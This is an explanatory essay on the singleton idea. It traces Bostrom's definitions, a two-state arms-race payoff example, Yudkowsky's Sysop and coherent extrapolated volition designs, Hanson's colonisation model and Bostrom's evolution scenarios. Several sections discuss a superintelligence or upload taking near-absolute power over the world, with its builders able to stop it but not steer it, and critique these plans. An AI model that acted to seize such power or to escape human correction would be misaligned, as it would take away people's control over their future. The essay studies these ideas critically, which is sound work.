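# The singleton: why early thinkers about AI risk considered a single world authority, and what the idea later cost them

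## What a singleton is and the problem it was meant to solve

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in work on the survival of humanity. Between about 2001 and 2014, he and several other founders of the study of AI risk argued that the world might need one. They worried that competing powers could not stop an arms race in weapons worse than nuclear ones, or keep competition from eroding what people value. They thought a single authority could do both, but warned that a bad one might last forever. The idea later gave some people a reason to race for AI and others a reason to criticize AI safety researchers. Many of those researchers now reject the idea or accept it only with qualifications.

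### Bostrom's definition

The word "singleton" first appeared in the appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which examined existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The appendix described one slow route to such a loss. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent resources on play, or on anything else unproductive, would lose ground to those that did not. A society could correct for this by taxing minds that did only productive work, but it would then fall behind societies without the tax. Bostrom concluded that the correction might work only if there were one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, an arrangement he called a singleton.

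Bostrom expanded these remarks in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a note he had written the year before. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He listed two powers that a singleton would have, neither of which the United Nations has. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

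Bostrom's first examples of a singleton are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. He then added a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a "transcending upload" that achieves world domination. An upload, or emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom had explained in his 2002 paper that once researchers had enhanced an upload past a certain point, it could work out how to make itself smarter, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one person's copy would reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed roughly where they were, and it could stop anyone else from following. He listed this scenario as an existential disaster in 2002, but in the note he presents it as one way of having a singleton, which suggests he meant the word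 to be neutral.

Bostrom's last two examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and he was willing to call those values, together with everyone who held them, an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code that required its followers to favour other followers might spread worldwide. Once enough people had adopted it and could see who was complying, the holdouts would have an interest in joining.

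These two cases stretch the definition. In a world of like-minded people, for example, it is hard to say who sets the taxes. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a looser test. Under that test, humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Some singletons do not fit that definition. Bostrom also pointed out that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and they or their representatives could decide its goals. A machine singleton might guarantee security in the background and otherwise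 be almost undetectable. According to *Singleton*, an entry on LessWrong, a community site for writing about AI and rationality, a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy it on coming to power.

Bostrom grouped such different things together because he thought they shared one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems.

### Two states and an arms race

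In a coordination problem, parties acting in their own interest produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Suppose that two states each choose whether to arm or show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets 3, where a higher number means a better result for that state. If only one arms, it gets 4 because it can now bully the other, which gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1 because both have paid for weapons and neither has gained an advantage.

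If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A whatever B does, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates restraint. B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both restrained. Talking beforehand does not help, because a state that has promised restraint still gains by breaking the promise.

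Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises whenever each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Neither side has to be malicious or confused, and each needs to know only its own payoffs.

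Bostrom used the same vocabulary in 2002 for molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines with atomic precision. He cited an argument that rivals with it would have "dominant incentives" to build up their weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

An enforcer can change the outcome by subtracting 2 from the payoff of any state that arms. A state that arms while its neighbour restrains then gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by restraining. A state that arms against an armed neighbour gets 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it would get by restraining. Each state now does better by restraining whatever the other does, so both restrain and each gets 3. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, and as long as both states believe it will be imposed, it never has to be.

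But an enforcer strong enough to do this to either state can also take from both for its own benefit. Suppose it takes 2 from each regardless of what they do. Restraint still dominates, since the levy lowers every payoff equally, but each state ends with 3 − 2 = 1, the same as in the arms race. The table shows the payoffs in all three situations, with A's first.

| | No enforcer | Penalty of 2 for arming | The same penalty, plus a levy of 2 |
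|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A arms | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Only B arms | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Both arm | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |

With a levy of 3, the states would be worse off than in the arms race but would still have no reason to arm. The penalty and the levy correspond fairly closely to the two powers in Bostrom's definition, suppressing threats and controlling taxation. An agency with both powers can end the race and keep all the gains from ending it.

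Rivals can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the dilemma at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. Commenting on the experiment, the mathematician John Nash described a strategy of cooperating until the other side defects, and then never again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this strategy can be stable in a game with no fixed end. In the example, a state that keeps to restraint collects 3 in every round, while one that breaks it collects 4 once and 1 in each later round, so restraint is worth more whenever the chance of another round is above one in three. But retaliation cannot deter a state that can destroy or subdue its rival in a single round, and the writers on AI risk were thinking about technologies that might make this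 possible.

Shared values would also change the game. If each state cared about the other's payoff as much as its own, it would add the two together. If its neighbour showed restraint, the total would be 6 for restraint and 4 for arming. If its neighbour armed, the totals would be 4 and 2. Restraint is better in both cases, and no enforcer takes a levy. This is presumably why Bostrom could put converging values in the same class as a world state. But nobody knows how to make the values of rival powers converge.

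### The older argument about a common ruler

Philosophers had long argued over whether a ruler above all other rulers would keep the peace or abuse its power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dante held that two equal rulers in conflict need a third party with jurisdiction over both. He thought a monarch who possessed the whole earth would not abuse this power, because he would have nothing left to want. Kant instead expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Hobbes thought a world sovereign unnecessary, because life among rival states is less miserable than life among ungoverned individuals. Rousseau thought a federation of Europe would take a revolution, which might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

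John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* contains both halves of the two-state example. Locke argued that people form a society partly because a common authority they can appeal to ends the state of war between them. But he also argued that no one can consent to absolute, arbitrary power over his own life, so he wanted an authority that could impose the penalty but not the levy. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1992), the political scientist Barry Weingast similarly argued that thriving markets need strong limits on the state's ability to confiscate wealth, and he credited federalism with providing such limits in England and the United States.

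That remedy is harder to apply to a singleton. Provinces, courts and neighbouring countries restrain an ordinary government because they can resist or outlast it, but a singleton can by definition defeat any challenge to its supremacy. Its founders probably have to build in any means of holding it to its promises before it has the power to refuse.

### Where machine intelligence comes in

The definition of a singleton doesn't require AI. Early writers connected the two because they thought AI might produce a singleton quickly and without anyone agreeing to it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) established the standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is the process that might create one. Yudkowsky traced that idea to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good in *Intelligence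 Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a process in which programs become able to substitute for people in almost every field, including AI research, and progress then accelerates because the programs design their own successors.

Whoever controlled such a process, or the machine itself, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. If nobody does, the outcome is multipolar, with several independent powers at the top level, as there are today. A multipolar world can later turn into a singleton, but whether a singleton can turn back into a multipolar world is disputed. The essay *Paths to singleton* claims that singletons are always stable, while Bostrom wrote only that one might be, if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough.

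Bostrom also put forward the singleton hypothesis, the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called the question open but thought the hypothesis more likely true than not. The hypothesis is a prediction, so a person can accept it while dreading the result.

### The early writers, and the trouble with the idea

Four people did much of the early work, and little of it appeared in journals of international relations. Bostrom was at Yale when the 2002 paper came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and had moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by the time he wrote the note. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and published his designs online. Robin Hanson, an economist, had modelled a wasteful race to colonise space in a 1998 paper that Bostrom drew on.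 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI progress on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts. Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, asked in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) whether competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow AI down.

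These writers wanted to prevent races, but the idea of a singleton can start one. In the example, the enforcer takes 2 from each state and so collects 4, as much as a state could get by being the only one to arm. Each state therefore has a reason to want the position, and a stronger reason to keep its rival from getting it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander compared superintelligence to the early American lead in nuclear weapons. He argued that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it before the lead disappears, perhaps for a bloodless regime change abroad.

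Opponents could also draw on existing criticisms of world government. Its critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, range from radicals and postcolonial thinkers to liberals and the far right. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the dangers as less diversity and competition, no possibility of emigrating, and global despotism. A defender of the singleton can reply that the concept covers more than world government, but this is unlikely to reassure many critics, because it also covers rule by one machine or one uploaded person.

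The definition also doesn't specify who would rule. A republic and a dictatorship both fit it, so two people could agree that the world needs a singleton and still strongly oppose each other over which kind. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could select its goals, leaving a world that reflected only the "idiosyncratic values" of the AI's owners or designers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself.

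## 2001–2004: Yudkowsky's designs for a governing machine

Yudkowsky shared Bostrom's worry that the builders of the first superintelligence would choose its goals to suit themselves. Between 2001 and 2004 he published two proposals for preventing this, neither of which left a human in charge once the machine was running. The first was a machine that would run the physical world as an operating system runs a computer, and would stop anyone from harming anyone else. The second was a procedure for working out what humanity as a whole would want. The machine would then act on the result.

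### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky was already defending the first idea in March 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined a thousand people who each want to upload themselves and grow into minds far more capable than any human's. If they fight it out, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. He thought that nobody could escape such a mind, even by fleeing to another galaxy, and that mutual deterrence would fail. A single machine that all thousand trusted might have only a 30% chance of working, but that would still give each of them odds three hundred times better than fighting.

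The 30% was a guess, though on these assumptions any figure above 0.1% would lead to the same conclusion. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that it treats all failures as equally bad. Someone who loses the fight dies, but someone living under a machine that has gone wrong might be worse off than dead, possibly forever. Yudkowsky did see a danger in giving the job to a person. When his correspondent asked to take the role himself, Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't see the man's source code and almost certainly wouldn't trust it if he could.

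In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the idea at length. "Friendly AI" was his name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. He expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly and develop nanotechnology, which would give it nearly absolute physical power over the world, whether or not it chose to use that power. He predicted that a Friendly AI would use it to become or build a Sysop (short for "system operator"), which he defined in the glossary as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself."

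He reached this prediction by considering the "polises" in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, communities of uploaded people that each run on their own hardware. Suppose every new superintelligence founded a polis with its own rules. If attack is stronger than defence at the limit of technology, peace lasts only until the first aggressor appears, and Yudkowsky compared waiting for one to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence is stronger, nobody can conquer anybody, but a ruler could create trillions of minds and torture them in a "hell polis" that no one could break into. A Sysop underneath all the polises would prevent both outcomes.

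Suppose, to put numbers on the card argument, that each new AI has a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, independently of the rest. The chance of meeting no aggressor would then be about 36% among the first 52 AIs and about 2% among the first 200. This assumes that the existing AIs do nothing to screen or restrain newcomers. If they jointly policed every newcomer, the risk from each might fall close to zero, but the group would itself come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

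### A weapon, and a wish to be left alone

Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop offering each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with an equal share of the solar system. Owners could do what they liked with their matter, but only through the Sysop's interface, much as a computer program can open a file only through the operating system.

Suppose an inhabitant wants to build a laser. The Sysop allows lasers, so she can use one to cut rock. If she tries to turn some of her matter into a laser aimed at her neighbour's house, she gets an "illegal operation" error and the matter stays as it was. Yudkowsky described no police and no punishment. The shot could go ahead if the neighbour had explicitly agreed to it, because the rule forbids only harm without consent.

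If the neighbour wanted nothing to do with any of this, the interface could become transparent for him, so that his matter would behave like ordinary matter unless he tried to hurt somebody. He could also stay on Earth and live with twentieth-century technology, but he could not leave the Sysop's reach. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a correspondent who wanted to "run from sysopian space" that his starship would consist of "SysopMatter", like everything else in the solar system, and that his tools would make more of it when he arrived. Unmodified living bodies could probably do without SysopMatter. Even on Earth the Sysop would keep an unobtrusive watch, in case someone created an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

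Some of the list's libertarians objected to this. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that the Sysop would restrict what he could do with computing material that his own machines had made. He saw a choice between freedom with a risk of destruction and a cage that was safe from nearly everything, and he chose freedom. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics, quoted by Fehlinger (2001) in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, was to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. The challenge works against people who imagine a fussy tyrant. But a person can also object to having a master who never refuses him anything, and the challenge excluded "intangible" answers such as having one's machines fully under one's own control, which was exactly Worley's complaint.

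The rule about consent also needs someone to interpret it, because an operating system can check permissions mechanically only after somebody has decided who counts as a person and what counts as permission. One correspondent asked whether he could create minds of roughly human level, hurt them in an experiment and then delete them. Yudkowsky said no, if the simulation was detailed enough for them to count as citizens. Another asked about a conscious companion who would take herself apart after 24 hours and whose maker had given her a memory of agreeing to it. In the same thread (2001), Yudkowsky said this was probably child abuse but admitted that he wasn't sure.

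### Rule without a ruler

Yudkowsky answered the charge of despotism by distinguishing absolute physical power from absolute social power. He said a being could have absolute physical power and never use it in a way that anyone would find obnoxious. People are right to fear powerful people, he argued, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power, but a mind that did not evolve need not have this tendency. He made the same case in 2008 against Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts.

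He made this point most strongly in December 2001, after the writer Damien Broderick suggested calling the Sysop a Custodian or a Steward. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected these names because they suggest a human official with authority over other humans. He wrote that if the Sysop were a human mind, most of the idea would be nonsense and the rest dangerous, but that a superintelligence's motives could be as solid and impartial as physical law. A rule against hurting people might hold because a Sysop predicts the harm and blocks it, because an unconscious layer of software doesn't allow it, or because a superintelligence has adjusted the laws of physics. He asked what difference the mechanism would make to anything except human psychology.

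Unlike the law of gravity, a Sysop has designers, and any mistake they made about its goals would bind people as tightly as the rule against harm. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had said that his support for an AI taking such power depended strictly on the premise that power corrupts only humans. He supported this premise with an argument about evolution, but no such machine existed to test it on. Even if the premise were true, an incorruptible machine could still impartially enforce the wrong rule on everyone.

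Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed unpredictably over a very long time, and whether its clients could unanimously agree to get rid of it. In a second reply to the thread (2001), Yudkowsky said that a Sysop was only a Friendly superintelligence that had concluded the role was useful, so it would give up the role if the scenario broke down. This answer covers a Sysop that still has good goals and finds it has chosen a bad way to pursue them, but not one whose goals have drifted, which was closer to what Fehlinger feared.

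The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised a different objection in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (August 2001). He declared that "stable states are dead states", and preferred a society that keeps evolving, suffers disasters and develops countermeasures. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because he would need accurate information about everybody's preferences. He argued that a Sysop would have to process about as much information as the whole society it protected. As that society grew more complex, the Sysop would have to limit its growth or use up most of its resources on monitoring.

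Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied to him point by point in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (Atkins, 2001). He thought the Sysop could store what it learned about each new thing and spread copies of itself, so that monitoring would be a steady overhead like electricity or government. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops under it. But the Constitution can be amended and relies on people to enforce it, whereas a Sysop would enforce its own rules.

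Sandberg also warned that opponents could use the idea to portray transhumanists as people who wanted a computer to rule the world. Atkins told him that the institute had months before removed nearly all references to the idea from its website. The institute now spoke of a "Transition Guide", an AI that would see humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had launched that June, still discussed the Sysop at length.

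### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had begun to doubt the rule the Sysop was meant to enforce. He wrote that he had once wanted to forbid even the smallest touch without consent, but was no longer sure. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) therefore left the rules open and described a way for an AI to find out which rules humanity would want.

Yudkowsky started from the difference between a decision and what he called a volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out the volitions of everyone alive, about six billion people at the time, and the programmers would count for no more than anyone else.

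The AI would do this by modelling how people's wishes would change under four conditions. The first is knowing more, as with Fred and the diamond. The second is thinking faster, which Yudkowsky stretched to include thinking better. The third is being more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once his hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. The fourth is having "grown up farther together", so the AI would model people influencing one another rather than each person thinking alone.

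Such predictions could fail in several ways, and Yudkowsky named three quantities for the AI to track. "Spread" is how unpredictable a wish becomes as the AI extrapolates it. "Muddle" is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when a person would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Extrapolated wishes cohere when many of them agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. The AI weighs the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for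 reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

Where wishes conflict or the future is too uncertain, the AI leaves the options open and waits for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, but he hoped otherwise, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes and hatreds tend to cancel out. He wrote that the wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis oppose each other, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. He gave no evidence that most people would become more like Gandhi, and he called his own intuition on a closely related point "worthless reasoning".

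Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", a starting point that would first determine what humanity would like to replace it with. The replacement could be a constitution, a legislature, another AI or nothing, so the result would not have to be a permanent government. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his rules about coherence might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He reclassified the rules as features that a later system might have, but left both views in the text. He imagined the AI giving "emergency first aid" while people grew wiser, until they could safely settle things by direct vote.

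### Why consult everyone

Moral progress was one reason for this indirect design. People once regarded slavery as normal, and Yudkowsky expected later generations to find some present custom as shocking as slavery seems now. If programmers wrote a short list of moral principles into an AI, they would make their own mistakes permanent and lose everything they forgot to list. He also thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger vote on the future than anyone else, and one of his stated aims was to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny.

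Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. He asked readers to imagine al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong, and to consider what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They could tell him to distrust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would believe if he knew more, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky said he followed the same advice he would give them.

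In the example of the two arming states, this amounts to promising that whichever state becomes the enforcer will collect no levy. If both states trust the promise, neither loses much when the other becomes the enforcer first. But each has to believe that its rival will actually run the procedure, and run it correctly. The reasoning also leaves out anyone who simply wants to own the world. Yudkowsky set such people aside before asking whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight about, and wrote that even then he didn't know.

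### Who chooses the procedure and who checks it

Under coherent extrapolated volition, a procedure would govern in place of rulers, but someone would have to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers would choose it and that their choice might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny, since different reasonable definitions of "volition" might lead to different final results. He thought they should be allowed at least three tries if the first definition failed. He estimated that this gave them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of three options conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. That figure leaves out most of their influence, because the programmers would also write the three options.

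Once the AI was running, the programmers could stop it but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a yes, the programmers would have no further special role. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the plan needed a judge. He pointed out that any good future would contain something horrifying to people alive today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. A judge who recoiled from the outcome would have to work out whether the procedure had failed or had succeeded in going beyond his own morality.

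Yudkowsky described no way for a government, a rival laboratory or the public to inspect the procedure or confirm that the AI was following it. The AI would not explain itself afterwards either, because he thought displaying its reasoning would discourage people from inventing their own philosophies. In 2001 he had proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which a simulated version of the AI would face moral decisions with half its mind shut down, its safeguards off and false information to work from. An AI that passed might deserve its makers' trust, but everyone else would have to take the makers' word for the result.

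Yudkowsky's own essay contains a good argument against relying on anyone's word. He wrote that if Fred has heard the case and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. He added that different precautions apply to a "genie", because a machine lacks the human urge to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. But the people vouching for the machine would be human, and they would be making the same claim as the politician about six billion people.

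A reader, Christian Rovner, asked about a case in the essay where 80% of extrapolated humanity votes to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in the design ruled this out. He refused to add a bill of rights because it would impose the programmers' values on everyone, and he expected that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He also declined to start from each individual's separate volition, arguing that a collective procedure could later decide to leave individuals alone, but a system of separate individuals could not revise its own ground rules. His remaining safeguard was the Last Judge or whatever other test the theory of Friendly AI might require. Locke had wanted an authority with no power to plunder its subjects, but this design would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to grant that power.

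### Whether anyone should build them

Yudkowsky never presented either design as ready to build. In December 2001 he called the Sysop a prediction, not a decision, because the first Friendly superintelligence would have to judge whether the world needed one. In 2004 he told readers not to try coherent extrapolated volition at home, described his essay on it as already obsolete and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

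Yudkowsky kept coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal but postponed it. In the mid-2010s he wrote for Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the procedure as the best thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, for people who trust their ability to align one perfectly with a very complicated goal. It also describes the procedure as too complicated for the first AI, which should probably be a "Task AGI", a system that carries out limited jobs. The members of a project might then agree to use the procedure for their second AI.

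By 2025 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, describes this as a change from advocate of AI control to prophet of doom. The blogger remembers hearing him propose a global Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001. The documents clearly show that he reversed his position on bans. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had argued that nobody could stop the technology worldwide, and that outlawing AI research would make a rogue state or fringe group that cared less about safety more likely to take the lead.

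## 2004–2006: Bostrom's case for and against a singleton

Yudkowsky expected a machine to govern the world and asked how to make it safe, while Bostrom asked whether the world needed a single authority at all, machine or otherwise. In a 2004 paper on the future of evolution, Bostrom argued that free competition might slowly remove everything people value, and that only a singleton could prevent this. His 2005 note described both the advantages and the dangers of a singleton.

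### From a mailing list to two papers

Bostrom had been thinking about singletons since at least 1998. That year, Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments on a prediction by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. Bostrom, one of thirteen commenters, wrote that if several independent agents were still competing after that point, economics would help predict what they did, but he added in parentheses that he suspected there might not be several. He also thought that the first superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that those values would determine what the world became.

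A discussion on the Extropians list followed in September, and Bostrom used the word "singleton" there four years before it appeared in his paper on existential risks. He defined it as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physics and its own standards limit what it does. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". He later published a more cautious hypothesis, that a singleton will form eventually, without claiming that it will last.

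By November Bostrom was still looking for a good definition. He told the list that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with a single mind, and that a singleton would rule out the kind of wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson had modelled. The idea did not specify what the world would be efficient at, and a singleton might even aim to let everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

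Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, replied that this was a "noncoercive world government" and that the words sounded odd together. Bostrom answered that a singleton could, for example, make it physically impossible for uploads to hurt or rob each other, or to stop others by force from forming their own communities. Yudkowsky defended a very similar arrangement, the Sysop, on the same list sixteen months later.

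### Hanson's race to the frontier

Hanson (1998) built the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. It describes a wave of colonists spreading out from one star in "seeds", which land at "oases" such as other stars, grow into colonies and launch seeds of their own.

Hanson made four main assumptions. The colonists have varied values, or values that can change. Each colony is free to act on its values. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. And the wave has been travelling long enough for selection to have determined who is at the front. A reader objected that this assumed a superintelligence that wanted to expand and was "not singular". Hanson replied that he assumed only that some parts of our descendants would expand, and that they would do so in different ways.

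A colony that stays longer at an oasis grows richer and can launch more seeds. But dust and cosmic rays destroy seeds in flight, and they destroy more on longer trips. Let N be the number of seeds a colony can launch, and A the number it must launch for one to survive. On average, N/A of its seeds survive. If each trip covers a distance x, and landings are a time T apart, the colony's descendants advance at a speed of x/T. The front of the wave moves at the highest speed that keeps N/A at 1 or more.

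Hanson showed that colonies at the front must average exactly one surviving seed each (N/A = 1). Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, founding ten new colonies. A rival that launches earlier, when it has only 100 seeds, founds just one. But the rival's seed arrives sooner, and its descendants gain more time on every trip, until they take oases that the first colony's descendants would otherwise have reached. Colonists can trade any surplus above one surviving seed for speed, and those at the front have done so, which means that all the growth at the oases goes to replacing the seeds that die between them.

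This leaves nothing for any other purpose. If a colony at the front uses a tenth of its resources for art or comfort, it can launch only nine-tenths as many seeds, so an average of 0.9 seeds survive instead of one. If its descendants do the same, the expected number of colonies after 20 generations is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. They could avoid dying out by waiting longer at each oasis, but they would then fall behind the front.

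Colonists would also put enormous resources into the flight itself. If seeds die at a constant rate per unit of distance, making them twice as resistant to damage reduces the number needed to its square root. Where a trillion plain seeds were needed, a million of the tougher ones would be enough, so a colony would spend up to a million times more resources on each.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quoted, had drawn the opposite conclusion from selection. They thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would live long enough to settle the galaxy. But they added that this restraint would have to extend, with very high precision, to every state and every individual. A civilisation that could guarantee this would already have something close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

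It would also have to guarantee it early. In a March 1998 discussion of enforcement with Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, Hanson pointed out that colonists without property rights already move as fast as they can, so rights that had any effect would slow the wave of colonization. The resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would then grow roughly exponentially with their head start. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that such a race might be impossible to halt once it had begun.

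In the 2005 note, Bostrom said that Hanson's model predicts the burning of the cosmic commons without a singleton. Hanson's own conclusions were narrower. He compared the colonization wave to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that cannot support rapid growth, such as most starlight, which was his explanation for why the sky looks unused. Slower waves might later use what was left. He thought that neglecting these waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis, and he left property rights and other coordination among colonies to future work. In a popular restatement, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate, which allows for arrangements well short of a singleton.

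The model also depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel in short steps. Colonists who launched directly at very distant targets would go through few, and competition among them might favour different strategies.

### Two futures with nobody to enjoy them

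In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) applied the same kind of reasoning to an economy of digital minds. He had circulated a draft in May 2001 and outlined it in the appendix to his 2002 paper.

Bostrom began by attacking the "Panglossian view" that evolution can be trusted because it has already produced consciousness, language and rising prosperity. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent observers evolved, every observer would still live on one of the other planets and look back on a long record of progress. That record is therefore poor evidence that progress is likely. Even if past progress had been inevitable, the trend could still reverse.

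Bostrom then described two ways evolution might go wrong without any catastrophe. In the first, which he called "the mindless outsourcers", engineers learn to split an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload might start by renting an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and later hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to decide what would best serve its goals. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and they would lose ground to more efficient competitors.

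Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society could be rich and extremely clever, but it would be "uninhabited", because nobody in it could benefit from the wealth. Bostrom worried that the machines might have no experiences, not that they would replace biological humans. He admitted that modules from different minds might never work well together, in which case something like a human mind could remain the most efficient unit, but he saw no strong reason to count on this.

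In the second future, "all-work-and-no-fun", beings are still conscious but lack most of what makes consciousness worth having. People now enjoy humour, love, games, music and friendship because these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a later economy, the most successful workers might be those who did nothing but intense, repetitive labour without a break.

Bostrom took this seriously because present comforts depend on unusual conditions. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries. People have fewer children than they could support, and children take many years to grow up. An upload could copy itself at once, and the copy would be an adult. The population might then double in days, much faster than any economy can grow, and drive incomes down to subsistence. A welfare programme that guaranteed every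 upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt unless it limited copying. At subsistence, an upload that spent time on poetry might not be able to pay for the computer it ran on.

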